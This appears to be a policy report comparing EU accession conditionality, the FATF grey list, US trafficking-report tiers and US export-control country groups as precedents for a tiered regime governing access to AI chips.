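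Bulgaria hoped for an invitation to join the OECD by the end of 2026. Its foreign minister used the bid to urge parliament to pass a package of laws by July, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession*. Even when the organization has promised nothing, the prospect of entry can help a minister by giving parliament a reason to act by a certain date.

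### Chapters, benchmarks and vetoes in the EU

EU leaders set the main conditions for membership at Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition within the EU, and the ability to carry out the obligations of membership. The leaders said that the EU's capacity to absorb new members, which a candidate cannot control, also mattered.

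Negotiators divide EU law into 35 chapters, such as taxation, food safety and the judiciary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, compares a candidate country's laws with each chapter and proposes benchmarks, which are specific tasks the candidate must complete. Some are conditions for opening a chapter and others for closing it. The chapters on courts and fundamental rights also have interim benchmarks, which a candidate must meet before it can close other chapters.

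EU member states decide unanimously whether to grant candidate status, begin talks, and open or close each group of chapters. At the end they must all sign and ratify an accession treaty, and the European Parliament must consent. One government can therefore stop a candidate at dozens of points, whatever the Commission recommends.

In 2020 the EU revised its method for accession talks, largely because France had refused to open talks with Albania and North Macedonia until it did. The revised method groups most chapters into six clusters. The fundamentals cluster, which covers the courts, rights, public administration and the economy, opens first and closes last. If a candidate backslides on reforms, the EU can pause talks, reopen closed chapters or cut funding. The change made progress easier to reverse but gave candidates no firmer assurance that the members would reward it.

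### Does the prospect of membership change states?

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier proposed the best-known account of EU conditionality in 2004. Their external incentives model treats accession as a bargain in which a government adopts an EU rule if the reward is worth more to it than the political cost at home. The reward counts for more when it is large and near, when the conditions are clear, and when the government believes it will get in if it complies and stay out if it doesn't. The idea resembles the earlier threshold for credible promotion, with domestic opposition added to the cost.

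They and their co-authors tested the model against two rival models in case studies of central and eastern Europe. In one, governments adopt rules because they come to see them as right. In the other, they copy rules that seem to work elsewhere. The incentives model explained most of the changes better, especially the rapid adoption of technical law once membership was a realistic prospect.

Political conditions had less consistent effects. Slovakia's prime minister Vladimír Mečiar ignored EU criticism in the 1990s because meeting the democratic conditions would have threatened his government's hold on power. The EU left Slovakia out of the first group of post-communist countries to start membership talks. After Mečiar lost office in 1998, a new government reformed quickly, and Slovakia joined the EU alongside that group in 2004. The offer of membership did not persuade Mečiar, but it seems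 to have strengthened politicians who already wanted reform.

Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz published a broader test in 2008. They followed democracy in 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004, and controlled for economic development and contacts with the EU. A prospect of membership had a strong and consistent effect on democracy, while offers of aid or partnership alone did not. However, the EU offered membership mainly to countries that were likely to democratise anyway, so the estimate may overstate the offer's effect.

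Later studies in the Western Balkans found weaker effects. Tina Freyburg and Solveig Richter (2010) used Croatia to argue that a government may not weigh costs and benefits in the usual way when a condition touches national identity, as with handing over wartime generals for trial. Richter and Natasha Wunsch (2020) studied Serbia and described how accession talks can strengthen a ruling party, which gains money, control over the negotiations and prestige from meeting EU leaders. Serbia could adopt laws on paper while its democracy got worse. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2020) reviewed their own model and thought it still fitted, since the promise of membership was less credible in the Balkans and the domestic costs were higher.

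Georgia is a recent case in which the demands of entry outweighed the appeal of membership. It became an EU candidate in December 2023, but the Commission now calls it "a candidate country in name only", according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026).

### Turkey's stalled talks

Turkey became a candidate for EU membership in 1999. Over the next five years it abolished the death penalty, reduced the army's role in politics and allowed broadcasts in Kurdish, all reforms that had long seemed unattainable. The EU opened membership talks with both Turkey and Croatia in October 2005. Croatia joined in 2013, and no country has joined since.

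The promise to Turkey was weaker from the start. Its negotiating framework guaranteed no outcome and allowed permanent limits on the movement of Turkish workers. In December 2006 the members froze eight chapters because Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus, an EU member it does not recognise. They also agreed to close no chapters until it did. France blocked several more in 2007 because President Nicolas Sarkozy opposed Turkish membership, and Cyprus blocked six in 2009. Turkey has opened 16 chapters and closed one, on science and research.

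In the German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Trends* surveys, the share of Turks who thought EU membership would be a good thing fell from 73% in 2004 to 38% in 2010. This decline came well before the mass arrests that followed the failed coup of 2016, so Turkey's later turn towards authoritarian rule can't explain it.

But that turn does explain why the talks have not recovered. EU ministers said in 2018 that they were at a standstill, and the Commission reported in November 2026 that legal action against elected officials and opposition figures had increased. Each side can now cite the other's behaviour as its reason for not moving. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan might have concentrated power anyway, but by then the EU had little left to offer him in return for restraint.

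### New conditions for North Macedonia

North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005, and from 2009 the Commission recommended opening talks. Greece objected to the country's name, then Macedonia, because a Greek region has the same name. It had blocked the country's entry to NATO for the same reason in 2008. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken an earlier agreement by doing so, but the dispute continued.

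In 2018 Greece and Macedonia agreed on the name North Macedonia, and the Macedonian parliament amended the constitution to adopt it. France blocked EU accession talks with the country in October 2019 while it sought changes to the accession process. In March 2020 EU members agreed to start the talks, but that November Bulgaria refused to approve the negotiating framework, citing disputes over language, history and the treatment of Bulgarians in North Macedonia.

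France brokered a compromise that allowed talks to begin formally in July 2022, but North Macedonia had to add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution before it could open the first cluster. The government lacked the two-thirds majority it needed, and in 2024 it lost an election to a party that opposed the amendment on those terms.

The Commission's 2026 report found that nobody had attempted the amendment, according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Progress Report* (2026). The Commission also noted that a joint committee on historical questions was meeting without results. Enlargement Commissioner Marta Kos said that the country was better prepared than before but that the "handbrake" was still on.

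Bulgaria has a reasonable argument for the constitutional amendment, since the protection of minorities is one of the Copenhagen criteria and North Macedonia's parliament accepted the 2022 terms. However, only 3,504 people described themselves as Bulgarian in the 2021 census, and the EU had not asked for the amendment when it recognised North Macedonia as a candidate. North Macedonia's government also has no assurance that this demand will be the last, since Bulgaria can use its veto again at every later step.

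Republika English's *Siljanovska* (2026) reports that North Macedonia's president, Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova, complained in November 2026 that the boundary between membership criteria and bilateral disputes was unclear, and that there were too few guarantees that meeting agreed conditions would bring progress. In September, Prime Minister Hristijan Mickoski had tried to obtain such a guarantee by offering to amend the constitution but delay the effect until every EU member had ratified the accession treaty, according to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia's PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026). By December, according to Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026), attention had moved to an action plan on minority rights as a test of trust before any amendment.

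Members have sometimes managed to separate a bilateral dispute from accession. Slovenia blocked Croatia's accession talks in 2008 over their sea border, then lifted the block in 2009 when both agreed to send the dispute to arbitration. This let Croatia continue the talks before the dispute was settled, though a border is easier to submit to a tribunal than a disagreement over national history.

### The front-runners in 2026

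Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made enlargement urgent for many EU governments, and Montenegro's accession talks have since sped up. Montenegro began talks in 2012 and closed three negotiating chapters in the first 12 years. It has closed 22 more since December 2024, for a total of 25 of 33 by 19 November 2026. Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, thought it realistic to close the rest by the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). These closures are provisional, and the EU may reopen any chapter until it has agreed on all of them.

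| Candidate | Talks began | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | June 2012 | 25 of 33 chapters provisionally closed; work on the accession treaty under way |
| Albania | July 2022 | All clusters open; interim rule-of-law benchmarks met |
| Moldova | June 2024 | Four clusters opened; ready to open the rest |
| Ukraine | June 2024 | Four clusters opened; ready to open the rest |

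Montenegro's reforms partly explain why its accession to the EU sped up, since it met the interim benchmarks on courts and rights in 2024. But member states had also become more interested in enlargement, which made the prospect of membership more credible, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

Albania waited years because the EU had tied its bid to North Macedonia's. The members separated the two in 2024, and Albania then opened all its negotiating clusters in little more than a year. Moldova's bid was similarly tied to Ukraine's. Hungary refused throughout 2025 to let Ukraine open its first cluster, so Moldova had to wait too, although Hungary had no comparable objection to Moldova. Linking candidates can keep a weaker one from being forgotten, but it also means that a veto against one delays the other.

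The Commission proposed one-year roadmaps for all four countries in November 2026. The target dates for the next steps are only indicative, and the member states still have to decide on them. December's meetings could raise the number of chapters opened or closed to 103, according to The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026).

### Membership in stages

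Several proposals would give candidates some of the benefits of EU membership before they become full members. In 2021, researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and the European Policy Centre in Belgrade suggested four stages. A country with moderate ratings from the Commission would get about half the funding a member receives and observer status in some EU bodies. Better ratings would bring more money and participation. In the third stage, the country would become a member with a vote but no veto, and it would gain full rights later.

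The EU has adopted parts of this idea. Its Growth Plan for the Western Balkans offers €6 billion in grants and loans for 2024–2027, paid out as governments complete agreed reforms. Money that one country forfeits can go to another. In November 2026 the Commission also proposed a more predictable way for candidates to join EU programmes and agencies before they become members (The New Union Post, *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration*, 2026).

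Early benefits help a government that faces an election long before it could join. They also give the EU something to withdraw if reforms stop. But a halfway stage can become permanent. Turkey entered a customs union with the EU at the end of 1995, partly as a step towards membership. Thirty years later, it still has to follow much of the EU's trade policy without a vote on it.

Officials have also discussed "reverse enlargement", an idea that circulated in Brussels in early 2026, under which Ukraine would join before finishing its reforms and earn its full rights afterwards. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports that in October the Commission proposed special arrangements that would "significantly limit" Ukraine's farm support and its access to the EU market for sensitive products. Ukraine would then be a member,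 but in a lower tier. The security and status of membership might still make that worth accepting for a country at war.

### What happens after entry

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in January 2007, although the Commission still saw serious shortcomings in their courts and anti-corruption efforts. The EU therefore created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, under which the Commission set benchmarks for each country and reported regularly on progress. For the first three years, the Commission could also have suspended other members' obligation to recognise the two countries' court decisions, but it never did. The monitoring continued until September 2023, more than 16 years after entry.

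The mechanism itself carried no fines, but the Netherlands and other members kept Bulgaria and Romania out of the Schengen area, where countries drop border checks, partly because of the monitoring reports. The Commission had judged both countries technically ready in 2011, but they did not become full participants until January 2025. Keeping them out preserved some leverage, but it also added a condition after they had met the formal ones.

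Lacatus and Sedelmeier (2020) found that Romania built stronger anti-corruption institutions than Bulgaria under the same monitoring. Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions of senior politicians, including a former prime minister. Later Romanian governments tried to weaken the prosecutors, so even Romania's better result depended on who held power there.

Hungary provides the clearest evidence that the EU has less leverage over a country after it joins. Hungary joined in 2004 as one of the best-prepared candidates. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Viktor Orbán's government wrote a new constitution, changed the electoral rules and forced many senior judges to retire early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the early retirements in 2012, but few of the judges got their old posts back. By 2020, the V-Dem research project no longer classed Hungary as a democracy.

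The EU could have refused to admit a country with this record, but it has no power to expel a member. It can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty, but only if all the other governments first agree that the member has seriously and persistently violated EU values. The European Parliament began this procedure against Hungary in 2018. Poland's government, which faced a similar case, promised for years to protect Hungary, and the members never reached a vote on sanctions.

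The EU found it easier to apply pressure by withholding money. In December 2022 the members froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds, and the Commission held back more. Hungary changed some laws on its courts, and a year later the Commission released about €10 billion, one day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection. Whatever the motive, Hungary could bargain over other countries' entry because it was already a member.

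Hungary is an exception among the countries that joined in 2004. Sedelmeier (2008) examined the EU's legal proceedings against its members and found that the new eastern members broke EU law less often than most older ones in their first four years of membership. Philip Levitz and Grigore Pop-Eleches (2010) compared them with other post-communist states and found slower reform after entry but no general backsliding. Both studies ended before Orbán's changes took effect. The evidence suggests that entry removes a restraint, and that most governments behave well without it but a determined one can do great damage.

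The Commission's October 2026 proposals respond to this problem. Future accession treaties could allow the EU to suspend a new member's voting rights after "serious backsliding", and could extend the period in which it may restrict a member's access to parts of the single market. The proposals are not legally binding (The New Union Post, *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews*, 2026). They would make membership somewhat less secure, and so less valuable, for the next members. But a sceptical government may be more willing to admit a country if it knows it can still object later.

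## How do countries get off the financial-crime grey list?

A country leaves the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) by completing a numbered list of tasks, so its route out is clearer than the one the European Union offers its candidates. The Group of Seven industrial powers created the FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering, and later widened its work to the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. The FATF has 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards elsewhere, so the network covers more than 200 countries and territories.

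The FATF keeps a grey list of countries working through an agreed plan and a black list of those it considers most dangerous. The black list currently contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as limiting financial dealings, and to check business with Myanmar more closely.

Grey-listing carries no formal sanctions, and much of its effect comes from private decisions by banks. After the October 2026 update, the US Treasury's financial-crime office told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank may respond by asking a customer for more documents, charging more or closing the account.

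### How a country gets onto the list

The process usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries rate a country's laws against 40 recommendations. They also rate its results on 11 outcomes, such as whether it actually convicts money launderers. Under the October 2024 version of the FATF's procedures, which it amended again in June 2026, a country goes forward for closer review if it meets any one of four tests:

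- It gets one of the two lowest ratings on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations.
- It gets one of those ratings on at least three of six core recommendations.
- It rates low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two lows.
- It rates low on at least six outcomes.

The first threshold was 20 recommendations in the previous round of evaluations, so that test has become stricter. A member with "direct and specific knowledge" of a serious risk can also nominate a country, which leaves more room for judgement.

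A country that fails the evaluation normally has a year to fix the problems before the FATF considers listing it. If it has not done enough by then, a regional group of experts draws up an action plan with a deadline for each item, in consultation with the government. The FATF also asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan before it lists the country.

### Progress reports, a visit and a decision

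The regional groups meet three times a year to review progress. If a country misses the deadlines for most of its plan, the FATF can ask banks everywhere to apply closer checks to it, which in effect moves it to the black list. This happened to Myanmar in October 2022.

Vietnam now faces a similar warning. The deadlines for ten items in its plan had all passed by May 2025, and the FATF will consider further steps if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). Vietnam has been late for well over a year without being moved to the blacklist, which suggests that missed deadlines lead to negotiation more often than to a penalty.

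When a country has completed its plan, at least five experts visit, normally for two days, and meet ministers, officials and private companies. The plenary then decides on removal at its next meeting, in February, June or October. Monaco, for example, passed the desk review of its plan in June 2026 but still had to clear the visit (Tanti 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It left the list on 30 October.

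The plenary works by consensus, but the rules make it harder for one hostile government to keep a country on the list. If the regional group agrees that a country is ready, its proposal stands unless the plenary reaches a consensus to change it. If neither the group nor the plenary can agree, the country's status does not change. An opponent therefore has its best chance of blocking removal in the regional group, where the discussion is most technical.

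### South Africa's 32 months

South Africa's evaluation, published in October 2021, found serious faults in the country's compliance with 20 of the FATF's 40 recommendations and rated it no higher than moderate on any of the 11 outcomes. Over the next year the government dealt with most of the 67 actions the evaluators recommended, and in December 2022 it enacted two laws amending its rules on companies, trusts, charities and terrorism. The FATF still found eight areas of weakness and added the country to the grey list in February 2023.

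The action plan turned those areas into 22 items. South Africa had to use financial intelligence more in investigations, seize more criminal assets, and give the authorities quick access to information about who really owns a company. It also had to supervise lawyers, estate agents and other non-bank businesses more closely. The final deadline was the end of January 2025.

| Plenary | Items complete or largely complete |
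|---|---|
| February 2023 | 0 of 22; South Africa joins the list |
| June 2024 | 8 |
| October 2024 | 16 |
| February 2025 | 20 |
| June 2025 | 22; the FATF approves a visit |
| October 2025 | South Africa leaves the list |

The last two items required South Africa to show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing. Prosecutors need years to build such cases, whereas a parliament can pass a law in weeks. South Africa missed the final deadline on these items, and the FATF let it finish them late. Inspectors visited in July 2025, and the country left the list in October together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025).

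Removal from the grey list did not end every consequence at once. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's, and South Africa stayed on it until early 2026.

### Eighteen countries, and how long they stay

The FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list in October 2026 and added no jurisdictions. Its June list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), had 22 names, so 18 remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

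By October 2024, the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly identified 112 of them, and 85 of those had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Over the next two years, the FATF removed 14 more and added eight. Most countries that enter the process therefore complete it, which has been far from true of EU candidates since 2013.

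The ten countries that left the grey list between October 2025 and October 2026 had spent an average of 34 months on it. Algeria took 20 months and Burkina Faso 56. These figures exclude countries that have been unable to leave. Syria and Yemen were added in 2010, and in 2014 the FATF judged that both had substantially completed their plans. War then prevented the required visits, and both countries are still listed. The FATF needs another way to decide cases when inspectors cannot travel, but it has not found one.

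### What listing costs

The highest well-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study by two economists at the International Monetary Fund of 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Listed countries often have weak institutions or unstable politics, which would deter investors anyway. To allow for this, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method that selects, from a large set of variables, those that predict either listing or capital flows, and then controls for them. They found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Separate estimates put the fall in foreign direct investment at about 3% of GDP.

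An effect of that size would eliminate most of the foreign capital that many developing countries receive, so small financial centres with unusually large flows may account for part of the average. The method also can't control for unmeasured causes, such as a corruption scandal that alarms both investors and the FATF.

Other studies find smaller effects or no consistent effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. They found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before, and they found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) examined bank flows for 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no consistent effect from the FATF's lists.

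The studies measure different flows, which explains some of the gap, and timing may explain more. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, point out that companies may adjust during the evaluation, before the formal listing. A study that compares the months just before and after listing would then miss part of the damage. The evidence supports a real cost for some countries, but 7.6% of GDP is a poor forecast for any particular one.

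### Does the list produce reforms that last?

Governments respond to the costs they expect, even if those costs turn out to be small. In a 2019 article and in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard faster than unlisted countries did. Morse attributes this largely to banks and investors, which treat the list as a sign of risk and so give governments a reason to act that the FATF could not supply alone.

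The Philippines enacted a law against terrorist financing in the same week as the June 2012 plenary, where it faced a possible downgrade. New laws are the easiest kind of reform to count, but they are weak evidence of whether police and prosecutors will use them after the pressure ends.

The list's own history gives reason for doubt, because 11 of the 18 countries now on it had left it before:

| Country | Left the list | Listed again |
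|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | February 2013 | June 2024 |
| Bolivia | June 2013 | June 2025 |
| Vietnam | February 2014 | June 2023 |
| Kenya | June 2014 | February 2024 |
| Nepal | June 2014 | February 2025 |
| Kuwait | February 2015 | February 2026 |
| Angola | February 2016 | October 2024 |
| Papua New Guinea | June 2016 | February 2026 |
| Laos | June 2017 | February 2025 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | February 2018 | June 2026 |
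| Iraq | June 2018 | June 2026 |

These countries generally completed their first plans under an older method that covered mainly laws and institutions. In 2013 the FATF adopted a new method that also rates results, and evaluators applied it country by country over the following decade. A country could fail the second time even if it had kept every law it had passed. The table shows that passing the older test did not leave these countries able to meet the newer one.

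No country that left the list after June 2018 is on it today. That is encouraging, because many of these countries had to show results as well as pass laws. But most have not yet had another full evaluation. Turkey, an early test, left the list in June 2024, and the plenary adopted its new evaluation two years later. South Africa's next evaluation is due to finish in 2027. Until more of these evaluations are published, nobody can say whether plans that require results produce more lasting change.

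### Who decides, and who gets listed

None of the 18 countries on the list is itself a member of the FATF, although Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which is a member. Members write the standards and make the final decisions. They can still be listed, as Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have been, but they can argue their case in the plenary as well as in the regional group. A listed non-member can present its progress to the regional group in person and has some representation through its regional body.

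The FATF has begun to let non-members participate a little more. Jamaica and Nigeria, which had both completed action plans earlier, took part in the June 2026 plenary as guests in their own right (FATF 2026), and a new consultative group brought in the chairs of the regional bodies. Neither change gives non-members a say in the FATF's decisions.

Rivalry between states has also affected the process. Pakistan joined the list in 2018 after the United States and its European allies nominated it, and China and Saudi Arabia reportedly dropped their objections only during the negotiations. Pakistan later asked the FATF to remove India as co-chair of the regional group reviewing it. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its plan, but it then received a second plan with seven more. India's foreign minister said that summer that his government had helped keep Pakistan listed.

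Pakistan finished both plans and left the list in October 2022, so politics probably influenced its listing and the length of its stay but did not stop it from leaving. India is still pressing its case. Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026) reported that India complained at the October 2026 meeting that Pakistan had failed to act against the militant leader Masood Azhar, while the FATF's president said Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing.

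The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but has never put it on its grey or black list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Listing would need consensus among the members, including China and India. A powerful country with friends among the members can thus avoid a label that a weaker one might receive.

The process has also put a heavy burden on poor countries. They have few trained investigators, and a bank that earns little from a small market may find it cheaper to leave than to carry out extra checks. In October 2024 the FATF responded by giving priority for review to its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. The threshold in the previous round was $5 billion.

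The FATF gives least developed countries (LDCs) extra protection by reviewing them as a priority only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk. They can also have two years, instead of one, to fix their shortcomings before being listed. The FATF expected the changes to cut the number of low-capacity countries it lists by up to half (FATF, 2024).

The change applies only to the new round of evaluations, so it does not release the five LDCs now on the list: Angola, Haiti, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Laos was a sixth until it graduated from LDC status in November 2026. Because the FATF uses the UN's list, countries now also lose their special protection from review when they graduate. Under the new priorities, some weak financial systems will get less scrutiny, but the FATF keeps the countries it passes over in a pool and can still start a review if new risks appear.

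### A watch list with a time limit

The FATF sets deadlines for tasks but no limit on how long a country may stay on the grey list. American law on human trafficking does the opposite. Under an act of 2000, the State Department grades governments' efforts against trafficking in a yearly report. Tier 1 countries meet a set of minimum standards. Tier 2 countries fall short but are making significant efforts to meet them, while Tier 3 countries are not making such efforts. Between Tiers 2 and 3 is the Tier 2 Watch List, for countries whose efforts are more doubtful, for example because they rest mainly on promises. A Tier 3 country can lose some American aid unless the president waives the penalty.

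Many governments stayed on the Watch List for years by promising to do better, so in 2008 Congress created an automatic downgrade. A country that has spent two years in a row on the Watch List, and would otherwise stay there for a third, drops to Tier 3. The secretary of state can waive the downgrade temporarily if the government has a written plan that would amount to significant efforts and is devoting enough resources to it. The law at first allowed two waivers in a row but now allows only one. After that, the country must move up to Tier 2 or down to Tier 3.

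The rule first took full effect in 2013, when six countries had used up their waivers. China, Russia and Uzbekistan fell to Tier 3, while Azerbaijan, Iraq and the Republic of the Congo rose to Tier 2. The time limit forced decisions, but China returned to the Watch List the next year and its time limit restarted. Congress narrowed that loophole in 2019. A country that has used a waiver, fallen to Tier 3 and then returned to the Watch List may now stay there for only one year.

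The political scientist Judith Kelley provides the most detailed evidence on whether the grades change behaviour. In a 2015 study, Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime after the report began to cover them, and more likely still if their grades were harsh. Kelley's *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017) adds leaked diplomatic cables, a survey of anti-trafficking groups and case studies. The cables show that officials worried about their country's grade and asked American diplomats how to improve it. Kelley concludes that concern for reputation explains much of the effect, which is consistent with presidents often waiving the aid penalty. As with Morse's research, the evidence that countries pass new laws is stronger than the evidence that crime falls.

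Critics have also accused the State Department of favouritism in its grades. Malaysia fell to Tier 3 in 2014, when its waivers ran out. A year later the department moved it back to the Watch List, shortly after Congress restricted fast-track approval of trade deals with Tier 3 countries. The United States was then negotiating a Pacific trade agreement that included Malaysia. Reuters reported that the department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its diplomats over the grades of 17 countries that year and had prevailed on only three. The department denied that politics had decided the grades.

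An automatic downgrade limits delay but does not remove discretion, because officials who want to spare a country can raise its grade before the rule applies. The State Department has a conflict of interest because it grades governments whose help it also needs on trade and security. A body that assessed countries for access to compute would have the same conflict if it also negotiated with them.

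## How have countries moved between groups in US export controls?

The US government moves countries between export control groups by issuing rules, and it has published no test for entry to the most favoured group. A country can leave the FATF's grey list by completing an action plan, but it has no such route to a better group under US export controls. Since 2018 the US has promoted India, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), among others, and demoted Russia and Hong Kong. In the 1990s it also sorted countries into four tiers for access to powerful computers. That system is the closest precedent for a tiered regime for AI chips.

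### What a placement changes

Country Groups matter mainly when an exporter looks for a licence exception, which would allow a shipment without an application, according to *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* by the training firm Learn Export Compliance. Before that step, the exporter finds out why the United States controls the item, for example to protect national security or to limit the spread of missiles. The exporter then checks an official chart to see whether the item needs a licence for a particular country, and looks for an exception if it does. Country Groups can also trigger extra restrictions on how a buyer may use the goods.

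| Group | Which countries | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Most members of four international export control groups | More licence exceptions |
| A:5 | 38 favoured partners, including Germany, Japan and India | Wide use of an exception for sensitive goods |
| A:6 | A second rank, including Israel, Singapore and South Africa | Narrower use of the same exception |
| B | Most of the world | Exceptions for some less sensitive goods |
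| D:1 to D:4 | Countries that raise security, nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile concerns | Fewer exceptions and more limits on use |
| D:5 | Countries under an American arms embargo | Tighter limits still |
| E | Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria | Very few exceptions |

Groups A:1 to A:4 are based on four regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The exception that distinguishes A:5, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers some military items, satellites and advanced industrial goods. A country can belong to several groups at once, and Israel and Taiwan appear in both A and D.

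### No procedure for governments

The Bureau of Industry and Security changes a country's placement by publishing a rule, which usually takes effect immediately. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau from the usual duty to give public notice and invite comments. The act also sets aside most court review and the general right to petition an agency for a new rule.

Some placements depend partly on facts that a country can influence. The first four columns of Group A mostly track membership of the international groups, and D:5 copies the State Department's list of arms embargoes. But the government makes exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which contains the official table, leaves Russia and Ukraine out of A:1 even though both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. It contains no test for A:5 or A:6.

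A foreign government can use diplomacy to ask for a move to a more favorable group, but it has no formal way to apply, demand reasons for a refusal or require a review. Companies in the UAE have a better-defined process for seeking approval to receive advanced chips or other sensitive goods, and the US commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

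### Better controls or closer ties?

| Place | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| India | August 2018 | From A:6 to A:5 |
| Russia | February 2020 | From A:2 and A:4 to D:2 and D:4 |
| Hong Kong | December 2020 | From A:6 and B to China's place in D |
| Ukraine | December 2020 | From D to B |
| Cambodia | November 2025 | Out of D:5, but still in D:1 |
| UAE | July 2026 | From D:3 and D:4 to A:5 |

Russia's demotion had the clearest link to export controls. Russia had not cooperated with American checks on buyers before licensing or on goods after delivery, according to EY's *US Government imposes stricter export restrictions on Russia and Yemen* (2020). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen* (2020) also cited concerns about weapons proliferation. Russia's continued membership in the missile and nuclear groups didn't protect its place in Group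 A, and by August 2026 it was in all five parts of Group D. The United States could use demotion similarly over chips, since it warned in November 2026 that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its newest rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

India's promotion followed both control reforms and strategic alignment. The United States removed India from three parts of Group D in 2011 and recognised it as a Major Defense Partner in June 2016. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime that month, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. The Federal Register (2018) cites the defence partnership and the three memberships as reasons for moving India to A:5 that August. Many exports to India then stopped needing a licence for national security reasons, and the Bureau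 replaced India with Chad in the regulations' example of a country facing that requirement.

India did change its own system, because joining these groups meant adopting their control lists. But the United States had campaigned for India's admission and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2017), had already begun to ease licensing in January 2017 to carry out the defence agreement. South Africa also belongs to three of the four groups but has stayed in A:6, so three memberships were not enough by themselves. India's closer partnership with the United States probably made the difference.

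Membership also doesn't easily explain Ukraine's promotion. By March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021) listed Ukraine in three of the four membership columns of Group A. But Ukraine had belonged to all four international groups since 2005, and the United States kept it in Group D for another 15 years. Closer relations after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 more likely explain the timing, though Ukraine may also have improved its enforcement.

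The UAE rose further than any of the others, although it belongs to none of the four groups and every other country in A:5 belongs to at least three. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Bureau credited the UAE with an effective trade control system and noted that an American export control officer works there. It wrote more about the UAE's military help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the Bureau valued at more than $1 trillion.

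The Bureau also limited what the UAE gained. Only government agencies and approved companies can use the main A:5 exception, and other buyers still need licences for advanced chips. The Bureau expected just 50 fewer licence applications a year. A government can promote a country for political reasons and still screen buyers one by one. This screening lowers the risk of diversion but makes the promotion less valuable to the country.

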